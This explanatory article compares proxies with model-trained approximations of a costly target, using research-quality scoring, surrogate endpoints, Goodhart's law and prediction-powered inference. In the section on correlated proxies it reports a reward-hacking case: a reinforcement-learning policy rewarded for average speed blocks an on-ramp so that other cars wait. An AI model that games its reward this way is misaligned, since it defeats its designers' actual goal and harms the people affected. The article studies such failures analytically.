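# Proxies and synthetic ground truth: a different signal versus a trained approximation of the target

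## Two kinds of substitute for a costly measurement

Many quantities people care about are slow or expensive to measure. A trial may take ten years to show whether a drug prolongs life, and a company may need six months to find out whether a website redesign keeps its users. People who cannot wait for the measurement, or cannot afford it, measure or compute something quicker or cheaper and act on that. There are two main kinds of substitute. A proxy is a different quantity that tends to rise and fall with the one of interest. A synthetic ground truth is a prediction of the quantity of interest, made by a model trained on measurements of it.

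The target is the quantity one wants to know or improve. Suppose a research funder wants to know the quality of 20,000 papers, and defines quality as the rating from 1 to 4 that a panel of experts would give each paper after reading it. That rating is the target, but the panel only has time for 500 papers. For the other 19,500, the funder could count the citations each paper received in its first year. The citation count is a proxy because it measures something other than quality but is somewhat correlated with it.

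Or the funder could train a model on the 500 rated papers. The model predicts a rating for each paper, and training repeatedly adjusts the model to shrink the gap between its predictions and the panel's ratings. The funder then runs the trained model on the remaining papers and treats its predictions as if they were the panel's ratings. These predictions are synthetic ground truth, or a trained approximation of the target.

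A label is the recorded value that a model learns to predict, here one of the panel's 500 ratings. The label may not equal the target. If the funder trained its model on citation counts because it had more of them, the model would learn to predict citations. Ground truth is the set of recorded values that people treat as correct when training or checking a model. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace the term to remote sensing in the 1960s, where one definition is information measured directly at ground level rather than interpreted from data gathered at a distance.

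In the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert panels score research from every university, and the scores steer public money. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting article quality scores with machine learning*, obtained provisional panel scores for 84,966 journal articles, trained models on up to half of the articles in each field and compared the predictions with the panels' scores for the rest. On a three-level scale, the best models matched the panels' scores 72% of the time in chemistry and in economics. The correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.03 in art and design to 0.56 in clinical medicine. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found a correlation of 0.57 between reviewers' scores and citation counts in a sample of 126 papers. These figures come from different papers and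 different reviewers, so they do not establish which substitute is better, but they suggest that a trained approximation is not necessarily more accurate than citation counts.

### Three tests

The most useful question about a substitute is what it was fitted to. The funder fitted its model to panel ratings, but nobody fitted the citation count to anything. The answer depends on the labels and has little to do with how sophisticated the model is. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) reports that ForeCite, a model that predicts citation counts, reaches a correlation of 0.826 with the real counts on biomedical papers. ForeCite is therefore a very good trained approximation of citations, but as a measure of quality its output is still an estimate of a proxy.

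The same question applies to judge models, which are language models that score other models' outputs. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) lists the training data of several judges. One learned from 20,000 human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers. Another, JudgeLM, learned from GPT-4's judgements on 100,000 tasks. If the target is what people prefer, the judge trained on votes approximates it directly, while JudgeLM approximates GPT-4's judgements, so how well it matches human preferences depends on how well GPT-4 does.

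A second test is whether more true labels would improve the substitute. If the panel rates another 500 papers, the funder can retrain its model on 1,000, and the predictions should improve until the model has used all the relevant information in the inputs. When Thelwall and colleagues trained models on a quarter of the articles instead of half, the models could predict fewer scores at any high level of accuracy. But performance doesn't depend only on the number of labels. Engineering had the most articles of any field, 12,511, and a correlation of only 0.27, while economics reached 0.51 with 1,083.

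The citation counts would not change. The funder could use the new ratings to judge how far to trust the counts and to work out a conversion, for example that forty citations usually go with a rating of 3. But if more citations always convert to a higher rating, the papers stay in the same order. In *proxymate*, Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) describe a software package that Meta uses to check both kinds of substitute. They make the same distinction between systematic bias, which rescaling can repair, and poor ranking, which can be fixed only by replacing the substitute or, if it is a model, retraining it.

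The third test is how the substitute fails. Citation counts, even accurate ones, mislead when the link between being cited and being good weakens or breaks, for instance because authors agree to cite one another or a flawed paper attracts many rebuttals, so users have to keep checking that link. The trained model goes wrong when it is applied to papers unlike the 500 it learned from (distribution shift). If all 500 came from clinical medicine, the model was trained on no history papers but will still produce a score for one, so users have to keep checking whether new papers resemble the 500.

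This test is the least clear-cut of the three. A link can also hold in one population and weaken in another, which looks much like distribution shift. The 2026 comparison that found a correlation of 0.57 also cites earlier work in which reviewers' scores and citation rates correlated at only 0.17 among accepted posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn papers. Darmon and colleagues accordingly apply the same two headings, measurement error and distribution shift, to every substitute. A trained model's link to its target can also break if authors discover which phrases raise its scores. Where the tests disagree, it seems best to classify the substitute by the question about fitting and use the other two tests to decide what to do about it.

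### Where the border blurs

A trained model may well use proxies as inputs. The largest models of Thelwall and colleagues used 1,000 inputs per article, including its citation count, its number of authors, the citation rate of its journal, and words and phrases from the title and abstract. The labels were panel scores, so the predictions are trained approximations of panel scores. They still depend on the proxies, so they would get worse if citations stopped tracking quality. The text inputs are also indirect. Thelwall and colleagues expected them to capture hot topics and common methods more than subtle signs of quality, and warned that a model might learn to recognise the subjects that the best groups work on, which they called "accurate but undesirable".

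Fitting can still make the same sort of data much more useful. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) studies a firm that wanted to choose customers for an intervention by its effect on revenue over 18 months. After the first month, predicting long-term revenue from short-term measures gave estimates of the effect indistinguishable from those based on the revenue eventually observed. Targeting directly on revenue from the first one to six months, a plain proxy, did not detectably beat what the firm was already doing.

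A language model that has only been given a prompt is harder to classify. Suppose the funder asks a general-purpose chatbot to rate each paper from 1 to 4. Nobody has fitted the chatbot to the panel's ratings, but its developers trained it on a huge amount of human writing, and usually on people's ratings of its answers, so it is more closely related to expert judgement than a citation count is. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) summarizes earlier studies in which ChatGPT's scores from a prompt alone tracked departments' average expert scores better than long-term citation rates did in most fields.

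But the chatbot behaves like a proxy in that its scores are not on the panel's scale. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) points out that a predicted score of 3.05 is nearly useless until someone converts it into a rank among the model's scores for other articles.

Extra labels do not reliably improve a prompted judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked language models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Adding rated examples to the prompt improved the accuracy of some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Opus 5. The models' written justifications often relied on crude rules about, for example, which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. A prompted judge therefore falls between a proxy and a trained approximation, and it is probably safer to treat it as a proxy until someone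 has fitted it to measurements of the target.

A proxy becomes synthetic ground truth once someone fits it to the target measurement. The benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) needed reference scores for 54 directories, but people scored only 15. The researchers tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 of the human ones on average, then used its scores as synthetic ground truth for the other 39. They decline to call the result "expert human labels" and acknowledge that most of the benchmark measures agreement with a model.

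### A confused vocabulary

"Proxy" and "synthetic ground truth" are not an established pair of terms. The nearest published match comes from a workshop of 26 experts on online experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "proxy metric", a single short-run measure such as clicks, from a "surrogate index", a prediction of the long-run outcome from such measures. The index is E[Y | S, X], the average long-run outcome Y among people with short-run measures S and background characteristics X. It gives the right answer about a new experiment only under some strong assumptions. Workshop participants also used "surrogate index" more loosely, for any function of short-run effects meant to estimate the long-run effect, including the short-run effect on its own.

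Other work uses "proxy" more broadly. Darmon and colleagues include both short-term behaviour and model predictions among "proxy outcomes", and *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) calls a judge model's verdict a "proxy score". A reward model's scores serve as the reward when developers train another model, and the phrase "proxy reward model" usually means a trained approximation. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) likewise calls its trained reward networks "proxies". In all these cases "proxy" means that the score is a substitute for the real thing, however it was produced. *FACTUM* (2026), a paper on detecting made-up citations, uses both vocabularies in one passage. It describes labels from a language model under the heading of ground-truth labelling, then defends that model as a "proxy for human judgment".

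"Surrogate" is also used for both kinds of substitute. The term began in medicine, where a surrogate endpoint is a proxy, an easier outcome that stands in for the one that matters, such as blood pressure for strokes. The surrogate index, however, is a trained approximation. In *Large language models as synthetic clinical experts to inform longitudinal rare-disease modeling* (2026), the "surrogate" approximates another substitute. It is a neural network trained to reproduce the labels of a language model, which itself stands in for a clinician.

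"Synthetic data" most often means generated examples. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (Offenhuber, 2025) describes artificial brain scans that researchers used to train a model to find rare tumours. Högberg and colleagues likewise use "synthetic ground truths" for generated or simulated data, including real lung scans into which researchers had inserted artificial cancer nodules. Those lung scans are partly fake, but their labels are certain because the researchers placed the nodules themselves. A trained approximation is close to the reverse, since the funder's model assigns a guessed label to a real paper.

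Some writers extend "synthetic" to a model's guesses. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) counts a model's labels and scores as synthetic data, and mentions a study at Google in which staff distinguished "golden" datasets, labelled by humans, from "silver" ones, labelled by models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses "synthetic labels" in the same sense, and found that they matched human labels on 97.5% of 3,212 samples. The task was narrow, checking answers against a reference, so this high agreement is little evidence of how well a model would label research quality.

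### Where ground truth comes from

The panel's ratings are the product of decisions. Högberg and colleagues argue that this is true of every ground truth, because somebody chose what to observe, which categories to allow and who would assign them, and other choices would have produced other "true" values. One of their examples is a classifier for the surface of Mars that was 74% accurate with 14 types of terrain. When the investigators assigned the same pixels to 5 coarser types, a new classifier reached 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on the use, since someone choosing a landing site for a rover may or may not need the finer distinctions. In a much-used dataset of mushrooms, the category "poisonous" includes those of unknown edibility, and users of the data can no longer tell which ones they were.

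Offenhuber finds three uses of the phrase "ground truth" in recent literature. Some writers use it to mean the best available evidence about the world. Others mean whatever the labellers recorded, whether the labellers were people or machines. A third group rejects the idea of a single correct answer and treats disagreement between annotators as useful information. The second, purely operational use allows a model's output to be called ground truth without misdescribing it, so readers cannot tell from the phrase alone whether people or machines produced the labels.

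REF panels award research up to four stars for quality. Thelwall and colleagues merged everything below three stars into one class, because very low scores were rare and none of the merged scores brings any funding. A model trained on the merged labels cannot learn to tell a one-star paper from a two-star paper. The REF deleted the individual scores under its privacy policy, so *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) gave each article the average score of the department that submitted it. As a result, a department's best and worst papers have the same value. The paper correctly calls these averages proxies.

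## Theory: when each substitute gives the right answer

A research funder can use a substitute to pick good papers from a pile or to test whether a new bonus scheme makes papers better. To pick papers, the substitute only has to correlate with the target among those papers. It can only be used to judge the scheme if the scheme moves the substitute and the target in the same direction, which even a high correlation doesn't guarantee.

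### A worked case

Suppose every paper has a citation score S and a quality T, both measured as distances from an average, with

S = U + A + e

T = 2U − 0.5A

U is the care that went into the paper and e is its luck in getting noticed. They are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A is the size of the bonus the funder pays authors for being cited, which is currently zero. A bonus would lead authors to shift time from research to promoting their papers, which would raise citations but lower quality.

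With A = 0, S has a variance of 2, T has a variance of 4 and their covariance is 2, so the correlation is 2/(√2 × 2) = 0.71. Citations are then a good guide for picking papers. Those with S = 2, for example, have an average quality of 2. But if the funder raises the bonus A by 1, citations S rise by 1 and quality T falls by 0.5, so a funder who watched only citations would conclude that the bonus had worked.

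Now suppose the funder trains a model to predict T from S, using a million papers written before the bonus and perfect measurements of T. The best prediction is S times the covariance of S and T divided by the variance of S. That ratio is 2/2, so the model learns T = S and predicts that the bonus will raise quality by 1. The model is exactly as misleading as the citation count, even though the funder trained it on correct values of the target itself. Adding another million papers from before the bonus would only give a more precise estimate of the same formula.

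### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers faced this problem early because they often judge treatments by surrogate endpoints such as blood pressure. Some defined a surrogate as any convenient measure that correlates well enough with the true outcome. Prentice (1989) proposed a stricter definition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. Under this definition, a measure is a surrogate only if a test of whether treatments affect it differently is also a valid test of whether they affect the true outcome differently.

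To make the definition checkable, Prentice required that the treatment carry no further information about the true outcome once one knows the surrogate. He wrote this in terms of death or disease rates over time. For the average of a single measurement, it becomes

E[T | S, A] = E[T | S]

where E[T | S, A] is the average of T among cases with a given S and A. The average of T under a treatment is the average of these values over whatever values of S occur under that treatment. If the criterion holds, the treatment can change T only by changing how often each value of S occurs, so a treatment that leaves S alone leaves T alone. Prentice added that S must help to predict T, and that a treatment's changes to S must not cancel out in their effect on T. Otherwise an effect on S would not imply an effect on T.

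The citation bonus violates the criterion. Among papers with a given S and A, U averages (S − A)/2, so quality averages S − 1.5A. So someone who knows a paper's citations still learns more about its quality from hearing that its author was working for a bonus.

Whether a measure qualifies depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice thought that blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs, which can prevent heart disease by another route. He also considered evaluating breast cancer screening programmes by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. "Advanced" must be defined broadly enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer. Screened and unscreened women with the diagnosis must also face the same risk, which is harder to achieve with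 a broader definition.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding measures that meet his criteria. He pointed to a large trial in which the treated group's blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol differed from the control group's, but deaths from heart disease did not differ as expected. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for people planning trials, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

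### The surrogate paradox

Prentice's criterion concerns whether a treatment affects the target at all, not the direction of the effect. Suppose ten patients each score 3 on some measure of health, and anyone whose score falls below 3 dies. A drug raises one patient's score by 20 and lowers the other nine patients' scores by 1 each. Nine patients die, even though the average score rises from 3 to 4.1, a higher score never harms anyone, and the drug affects survival only through the score.

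Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate that is positively associated with the target, but makes the target worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats but increased cardiac deaths. VanderWeele showed in 2013 that a positive association between surrogate and target does not guarantee that a treatment moves both in the same direction. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) traces this line of work back to 2007.

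The paradox can arise in several ways. With the ten patients, the drug raised the average while pushing most scores the wrong way. A treatment can also affect the target without going through the surrogate, as the bonus does when it takes time away from research. Or the surrogate and the target may be correlated only because something else causes both. In the worked case, citations don't improve quality, but careful work raises both. The diagrams in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* show the ideal surrogate as a link in a chain through which the treatment's whole effect on survival passes, and contrast this with a treatment that has two unconnected effects.

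The last two causes both contribute to the model's error in the worked case. The model predicted a gain of 1, but the true effect was a loss of 0.5, so it was off by 1.5. If the bonus did no harm, T would equal 2U and the true effect would be zero, but the model would have learned the same formula from the old papers and would still predict a gain of 1. The shared cause therefore accounts for 1 of the 1.5, and the bonus's harm accounts for the other 0.5.

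*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions, from earlier work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule the paradox out:

- Within each treatment group, higher values of the surrogate go with better outcomes.
- For every threshold, the treatment makes it at least as likely that the surrogate exceeds the threshold. (The drug given to the ten patients fails here.)
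- Among people with the same value of the surrogate, treated people do at least as well as untreated people.

The citation bonus meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because papers written under a bonus of 1 are on average 1.5 worse than older papers with the same number of citations. Checking the third condition requires measuring the target under the treatment, which the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers other conditions that researchers can test using only observed data. But passing such a test in one trial is informative about the next treatment only if that treatment works in much the same way.

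Some later accounts compare what would happen to the same people with and without the treatment. One of them, principal stratification, requires that the treatment affect the target only in people whose surrogate it also affects, and that the surrogate predict the target well. The bonus meets the first requirement trivially, because it changes every paper's citation score, yet quality still falls. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* reports that a surrogate can pass the tests of either the older or the newer framework and still produce the paradox.

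### What more labels can fix

A trained approximation can be wrong because the model fails to predict its labels, or because the labels differ from the target:

prediction − target = (prediction − label) + (label − target)

The first bracket is the prediction error and the second is the label error. A model trained on the panel's own ratings has no label error. If the labels are instead citation counts converted to the panel's scale, the label error may be large, and a model that predicts the converted counts perfectly will reproduce all of it.

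More data of the same kind reduces only the prediction error. It can help with random mistakes in the labels, because a model trained on many papers learns the average label for papers of a given kind, which may be closer to the target than most single labels are. But mistakes in a consistent direction don't average out. If the panel gives an extra half point to papers from famous universities, the model will learn to do the same, and more ratings will make it do so more reliably.

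The prediction error does not shrink to zero either. In the worked case, a model with unlimited data has an average squared error of 2, half the variance of T, because luck partly hides how careful the authors were. Better inputs would help more than more labels. For example, adding a second measure of attention, equal to U plus its own independent luck, would reduce the error to 1.33.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar split in its framework for models that help people make decisions about bail, medical care or child welfare. A measurement model connects the recorded label to what the decision-makers care about, and a prediction model predicts the result from the available inputs. Every such system contains a measurement model, though it is often unstated. In the paper's table of existing methods, five works on combining human and machine decisions assume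 that the label and the target are the same.

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which are labelled cases kept out of training. Guerdan and colleagues point out that this tests only the prediction model. A model can therefore have high held-out accuracy with any amount of label error.

Their framework includes five sources of bias. The label may mismeasure the target, as re-arrest mismeasures reoffending, and this can happen in any system. The other four arise when decisions affect outcomes:

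- **Intervention effects:** help that a family received in the past may have lowered its risk, so the records understate the risk without help.
- **Selective labels:** courts only find out whether defendants are re-arrested if they released them.
- **Selection bias:** past decisions favoured some groups over others, so the records contain too many outcomes from some groups and too few from others.
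- **Confounding:** decision-makers acted on information that also affects the outcome but is missing from the data.

A funder can mostly avoid these four problems by training a model on panel ratings of published papers rather than on the results of past grants, because rejected proposals produced no results to learn from.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment they take from Chouldechova and colleagues. It involves imagining that a model predicts its label perfectly and considering what problems would remain. For example, a model that perfectly predicted patients' medical costs could still fail to find the sickest patients, because cost and need are different things. Guerdan and colleagues also suggest training a model on one label and checking whether its predictions track other outcomes that experts consider relevant.

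In their setting the target is unobserved, so nobody can learn the measurement model from data. But the funder has 500 real ratings, so it can estimate the label error directly. Even a few true measurements are enough to correct many substitute scores for an average bias.

### Coverage and distribution shift

Training data reduces prediction error only for cases like those in the data. A training set has coverage of a kind of case if it contains enough examples for the model to learn to predict the target in such cases. The funder whose rated papers all came from clinical medicine had no coverage of history.

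Distribution shift can mean that the mix of cases has changed but the relationship between inputs and target has not. If history papers made up 5% of the training set and 40% of the new submissions, the model's average accuracy may drop. What it learned about history papers still holds, though, and the funder can improve the model by rating more of them. A change in the relationship itself is worse, because the old labels then train the model to make wrong predictions.

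A check for unfamiliar inputs can miss this second kind of change completely. The citation bonus moves the average S from 0 to 1, but about a quarter of the old papers already scored above 1, so the new scores don't look unfamiliar. Yet old papers with S = 1 had an average quality of 1, while new papers with the same score average −0.5.

The funder can repair the model by collecting quality ratings for papers written under bonuses of different sizes and giving the model the bonus size as an input. The model then learns T = S − 1.5A and correctly predicts that a bonus of 1 changes quality by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If the model received only citation scores, and half of the papers in the new training set had a bonus of 1, the best straight line through the data would have a slope of 0.83, and the model would still predict that the bonus improves quality.

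### Are the two kinds really one?

In the worked case, the model's prediction is just S, so the proxy and the trained approximation are the same number. One could conclude that there is no real distinction between them, and that a trained model is just another quantity that happens to correlate with the target.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, provide the mathematics for this view. They study reinforcement learning, in which developers train a policy (a model that chooses actions) to earn a high reward. The true reward R is what the designers want, and R̃ is the reward they actually use. The base policy is some ordinary pattern of behaviour, such as that of human drivers. R̃ is an r-correlated proxy if, over the situations and actions that the base policy produces, its correlation with R is r, and r is above zero:

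E[ (R̃ − mean of R̃)/σ̃ × (R − mean of R)/σ ] = r

Here σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The definition applies equally to a handwritten formula and a model trained on ratings.

Laidlaw and colleagues then prove that accurate trained rewards always qualify. If the average squared difference between R̃ and R is at most ε times the variance of R, then r is at least 1 − ε. The proof expands the average squared difference into the sum of the two variances and the squared gap between the means, minus twice the covariance. This total can be small only if the covariance is large, and dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations gives the bound. In the worked case, the squared error is 2 and the variance of T is 4, so ε is 0.5 and the lemma guarantees a correlation of at least 0.5. The actual correlation is 0.71, which equals the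 bound √(1 − ε) given by a slightly more careful version of the argument.

The guarantee covers only what the base policy does. In one simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, a few automated cars share a road with human drivers. The true aim is short commutes, but the reward is average speed, which is correlated with short commutes when people drive normally. A policy trained to maximise average speed learned to park a car on the on-ramp, which let the highway traffic flow freely while the cars behind it waited indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues call this reward hacking, which they define as optimising R̃ and getting less true reward than the base policy.

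They also prove how much improvement one can count on. Measured in standard deviations, the gain in true reward is at least

(1/r) × [gain in R̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the base policy's. With r = 0.71 and χ² = 1, R̃ has to improve by more than 0.71 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true gain. With r = 0.9, the figure is 0.44. The theorem applies only if the new policy never does anything that the base policy never did. All the old papers had a bonus of zero, so it guarantees nothing about a bonus of 1.

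The objection about danger is therefore hard to reject, because once somebody starts optimising, a good record on ordinary cases protects a trained model no better than it protects a proxy. But the two need different repairs. The funder can retrain its model on ratings of papers written under the bonus until the model gives the right answer, whereas those ratings don't change the citation counts. The funder could use the ratings to work out that it should subtract 1.5 from the counts for each unit of bonus, but the corrected count would then be a trained approximation.

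Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish learning from a fixed dataset, where the difficulty is a lack of coverage, from their own setting, where the difficulty is a misspecified reward. In practice, the difference in how the two can be repaired matters only to people who can measure the target under the new conditions. If quality takes ten years to assess, the funder can't retrain its model for ten years, and until then it has little reason to trust the model more than the citation count.

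### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link to a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can affect both kinds of substitute, but not equally.

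In the regressional form, selecting cases with high scores also selects for luck. In the worked case, papers with citations two standard deviations above average are only 1.41 standard deviations above average in quality. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on the theory of AI agents, treats it as the easiest form to overcome, because one can allow for the luck using Bayes' theorem.

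A well-fitted model already makes that allowance. It predicts a quality of 2.83 for the same papers, which matches their actual average. So this form mainly disappoints people who take a raw proxy at face value. The funder will still miss some careful papers that had bad luck, whichever substitute it uses. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether this form belongs under Goodhart's law, which seems fair, since the relationship between proxy and quality doesn't collapse.

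The extremal form occurs when selection leads into regions where the old relationship no longer holds. In one version, which is specific to fitted relationships, someone fits a simple curve that is accurate in the observed range, but the terms they left out become important outside it. Trained approximations are directly exposed to this error, and labels from the outer region can correct it. In the other version, the world itself changes at some boundary. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, an instrument reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for, so measured wind speed stops tracking wind damage. This version affects both proxies and trained models. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that extremal failures can occur with little notice.

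In the causal form, the person using the measure intervenes in a way that changes how the measure relates to the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' grades by altering the records, which teaches the pupils nothing. The citation bonus is another example, since it raises citations in ways unrelated to careful work. A proxy can fail this way whenever people can change it without changing the target. A trained approximation can fail this way when its training data came from passive observation, as the old papers did. Collecting more such data doesn't help, but data from interventions can.

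The adversarial form involves other people with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story of a colonial government in India that paid for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them. Authors attack a proxy when they agree to cite one another, and a trained approximation when they learn which phrases raise the scores a model gives them. The funder can retrain the model on examples of the trick, but the authors can then look for another, so a single round of new labels is unlikely to be enough.

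These categories are informal and don't show how badly a proxy will fail. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. If huge errors are common enough, most of the highest-scoring cases have huge errors. In the worked case with the bonus at zero, the luck is normally distributed and huge errors are extremely rare, so choosing papers with ever higher citations keeps yielding better papers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to cases where the discrepancy is not independent of the goal.

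A trained model may have a small average error on ordinary cases but an enormous error on some bizarre input, and an optimiser that searches widely enough may find that input.

### The surrogate index

The surrogate index, proposed by Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang, combines the two kinds of substitute. Suppose a company can test a redesign for only a month but wants to know its effect on three-year revenue, Y. It trains a model on past customers' records to predict Y from first-month measures S, such as visits and purchases, and background characteristics X. It then applies the model to every customer in the experiment and compares the average prediction for customers who got the redesign with the average for those who didn't.

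The company fitted the index to long-run revenue, but the inputs are proxies, and the index gives the right effect only if they respond to the redesign as good proxies should. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** among customers with the same X, nothing that affects the outcomes also affects who gets the redesign. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** among customers in the experiment with the same S and X, those who got the redesign do not differ in Y from those who didn't. This is Prentice's criterion, applied to all the short-term measures together.
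- **Comparability:** Y depends on S and X in the same way in the historical records and in the experiment. This rules out the more serious kind of distribution shift.

When these conditions hold, the index can give a more precise estimate of the treatment effect than the outcome it predicts. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* explains that the index discards variation in the long-term outcome that is unrelated to the treatment. In the worked case, the prediction has a variance of 2 and the outcome a variance of 4, so an experiment that used the index would need about half as many cases for the same precision. But surrogacy fails in that case, so the funder would get a precise but wrong estimate, a gain of 1, even if it assigned the bonus at random.

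Researchers use many short-term measures to make surrogacy more plausible, because together the measures are more likely to capture every route by which the treatment affects the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that this doesn't address surrogacy's other requirement, that no unobserved factor affect both the short-term measures and the long-term outcome. For example, keen customers may visit often and also stay for years, even though the visits don't cause them to stay. A redesign that increases visits will then look better than it is, and may even drive customers away.

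Adding measures also doesn't help if the historical data don't cover the change. Suppose the funder added the hours authors spend promoting their papers, which would be a strong sign of the bonus at work. Nobody promoted their papers before the bonus, so the old papers contain no evidence of how promotion affects quality, and the model can't learn how much to subtract for it.

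## Statistics: correcting many cheap scores with a few true ones

A funder can estimate the average quality of thousands of papers even if its substitute misjudges individual ones. It scores every paper with the substitute, measures the substitute's average error on a few papers that the panel has also rated, and subtracts that error from the average score. The statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and four colleagues published this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference (PPI), and researchers now often use it to correct the scores of judge models.

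### The correction step by step

Suppose the funder has already trained its model on 500 rated papers. The panel now rates another 500, drawn at random from the remaining 19,500. (Reusing the old 500 would understate the error, because a model usually does better on papers it learned from.) The funder then takes three steps:

1. It runs the model on the 19,000 papers that nobody has rated. The average score is 2.90.
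2. It runs the model on the 500 newly rated papers. The average score is 2.88, but the panel's average is 2.68, so the model scores papers 0.20 too high.
3. It subtracts 0.20 from 2.90 and estimates the average quality as 2.70.

If S is the model's score, T the panel's rating, N the number of unrated papers and n the number of newly rated ones, the estimator is

estimate = (average of S over the N papers) + (average of T − S over the n papers)

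The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the funder repeated the exercise with new random samples. This is true however bad the model is. If the model gave every paper an extra point, the average of S would rise by 1, the average of T − S would fall by 1, and the estimate would stay the same.

A bad model does make the estimate less precise. The variance of the estimate is

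Var(S)/N + Var(T − S)/n

Suppose the variance is 0.64 for the panel's ratings, 0.31 for the model's scores, and 0.33 for the differences between them. The average of the 500 ratings alone has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of √(0.64/500) = 0.036. PPI reduces it to √(0.31/19,000 + 0.33/500) = 0.026. Almost all of the remaining error comes from the 500 rated papers, so scoring millions more papers with the model would hardly help.

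In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) found something similar when they estimated how many of a shopping site's top four search results were relevant. With 30 searches labelled by people, the standard error was 4.45 percentage points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements of 300 more searches reduced it to 3.45, but adding 3,000 or 60,000 didn't reduce it further.

If the model tracks the ratings poorly, Var(T − S) can be larger than Var(T), and the funder would do better to ignore the model. A weighted version called PPI++ deals with this:

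estimate = (average of T over the n papers) + λ × [(average of S over the N papers) − (average of S over the n papers)]

When λ = 1, this is the original estimator rearranged. In the example, the model scored the rated papers 0.02 lower than the unrated ones, which suggests that the panel happened to get a slightly weak batch. The funder therefore raises the panel's average from 2.68 to 2.70. When λ = 0, the funder ignores the model. The most precise choice is

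λ = Cov(T, S) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(S)]

In practice the funder has to estimate λ from the same few ratings, which adds some noise. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows when this noise outweighs the benefit. For normally distributed data, PPI++ beats the true labels alone only if the correlation between S and T is at least 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.19 with 30 labels and 0.045 with 500.

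These formulas don't depend on where S came from, so the method works for proxies as well as trained approximations. When S is a citation count, λ also converts citations into rating points. If λ is 0.02 and the unrated papers have 12 citations on average while the rated ones have 11, the funder adds 0.02 to the panel's average. But a proxy may not help much. In 2018 Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang applied essentially the same correction to BLEU and ROUGE, which score a machine's text by the words it shares with a human's. The correction made their human labels only about 10% more efficient.

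The labelled cases have to come from the population the funder wants to know about. In the worked case with the citation bonus, papers written under a bonus of 1 have an average citation score of 1 and an average quality of −0.5. If the funder measured the quality of a few of those papers, it would find an average error of 1.5 and reach the right answer. If it used old papers instead, it would find no average error and conclude that quality had risen by 1.

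### The limit on the gain

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, ask how many extra true labels a substitute can be worth. If ρ is the correlation between S and T, PPI++ multiplies the effective number of labels by at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

Even with an unlimited supply of cheap scores, 500 labels are worth at most as much as 667 labels would be without the cheap scores if ρ = 0.5, about 980 if ρ = 0.7, and about 2,630 if ρ = 0.9. With 19,000 cheap scores and ρ = 0.7, the 500 labels are worth about 957.

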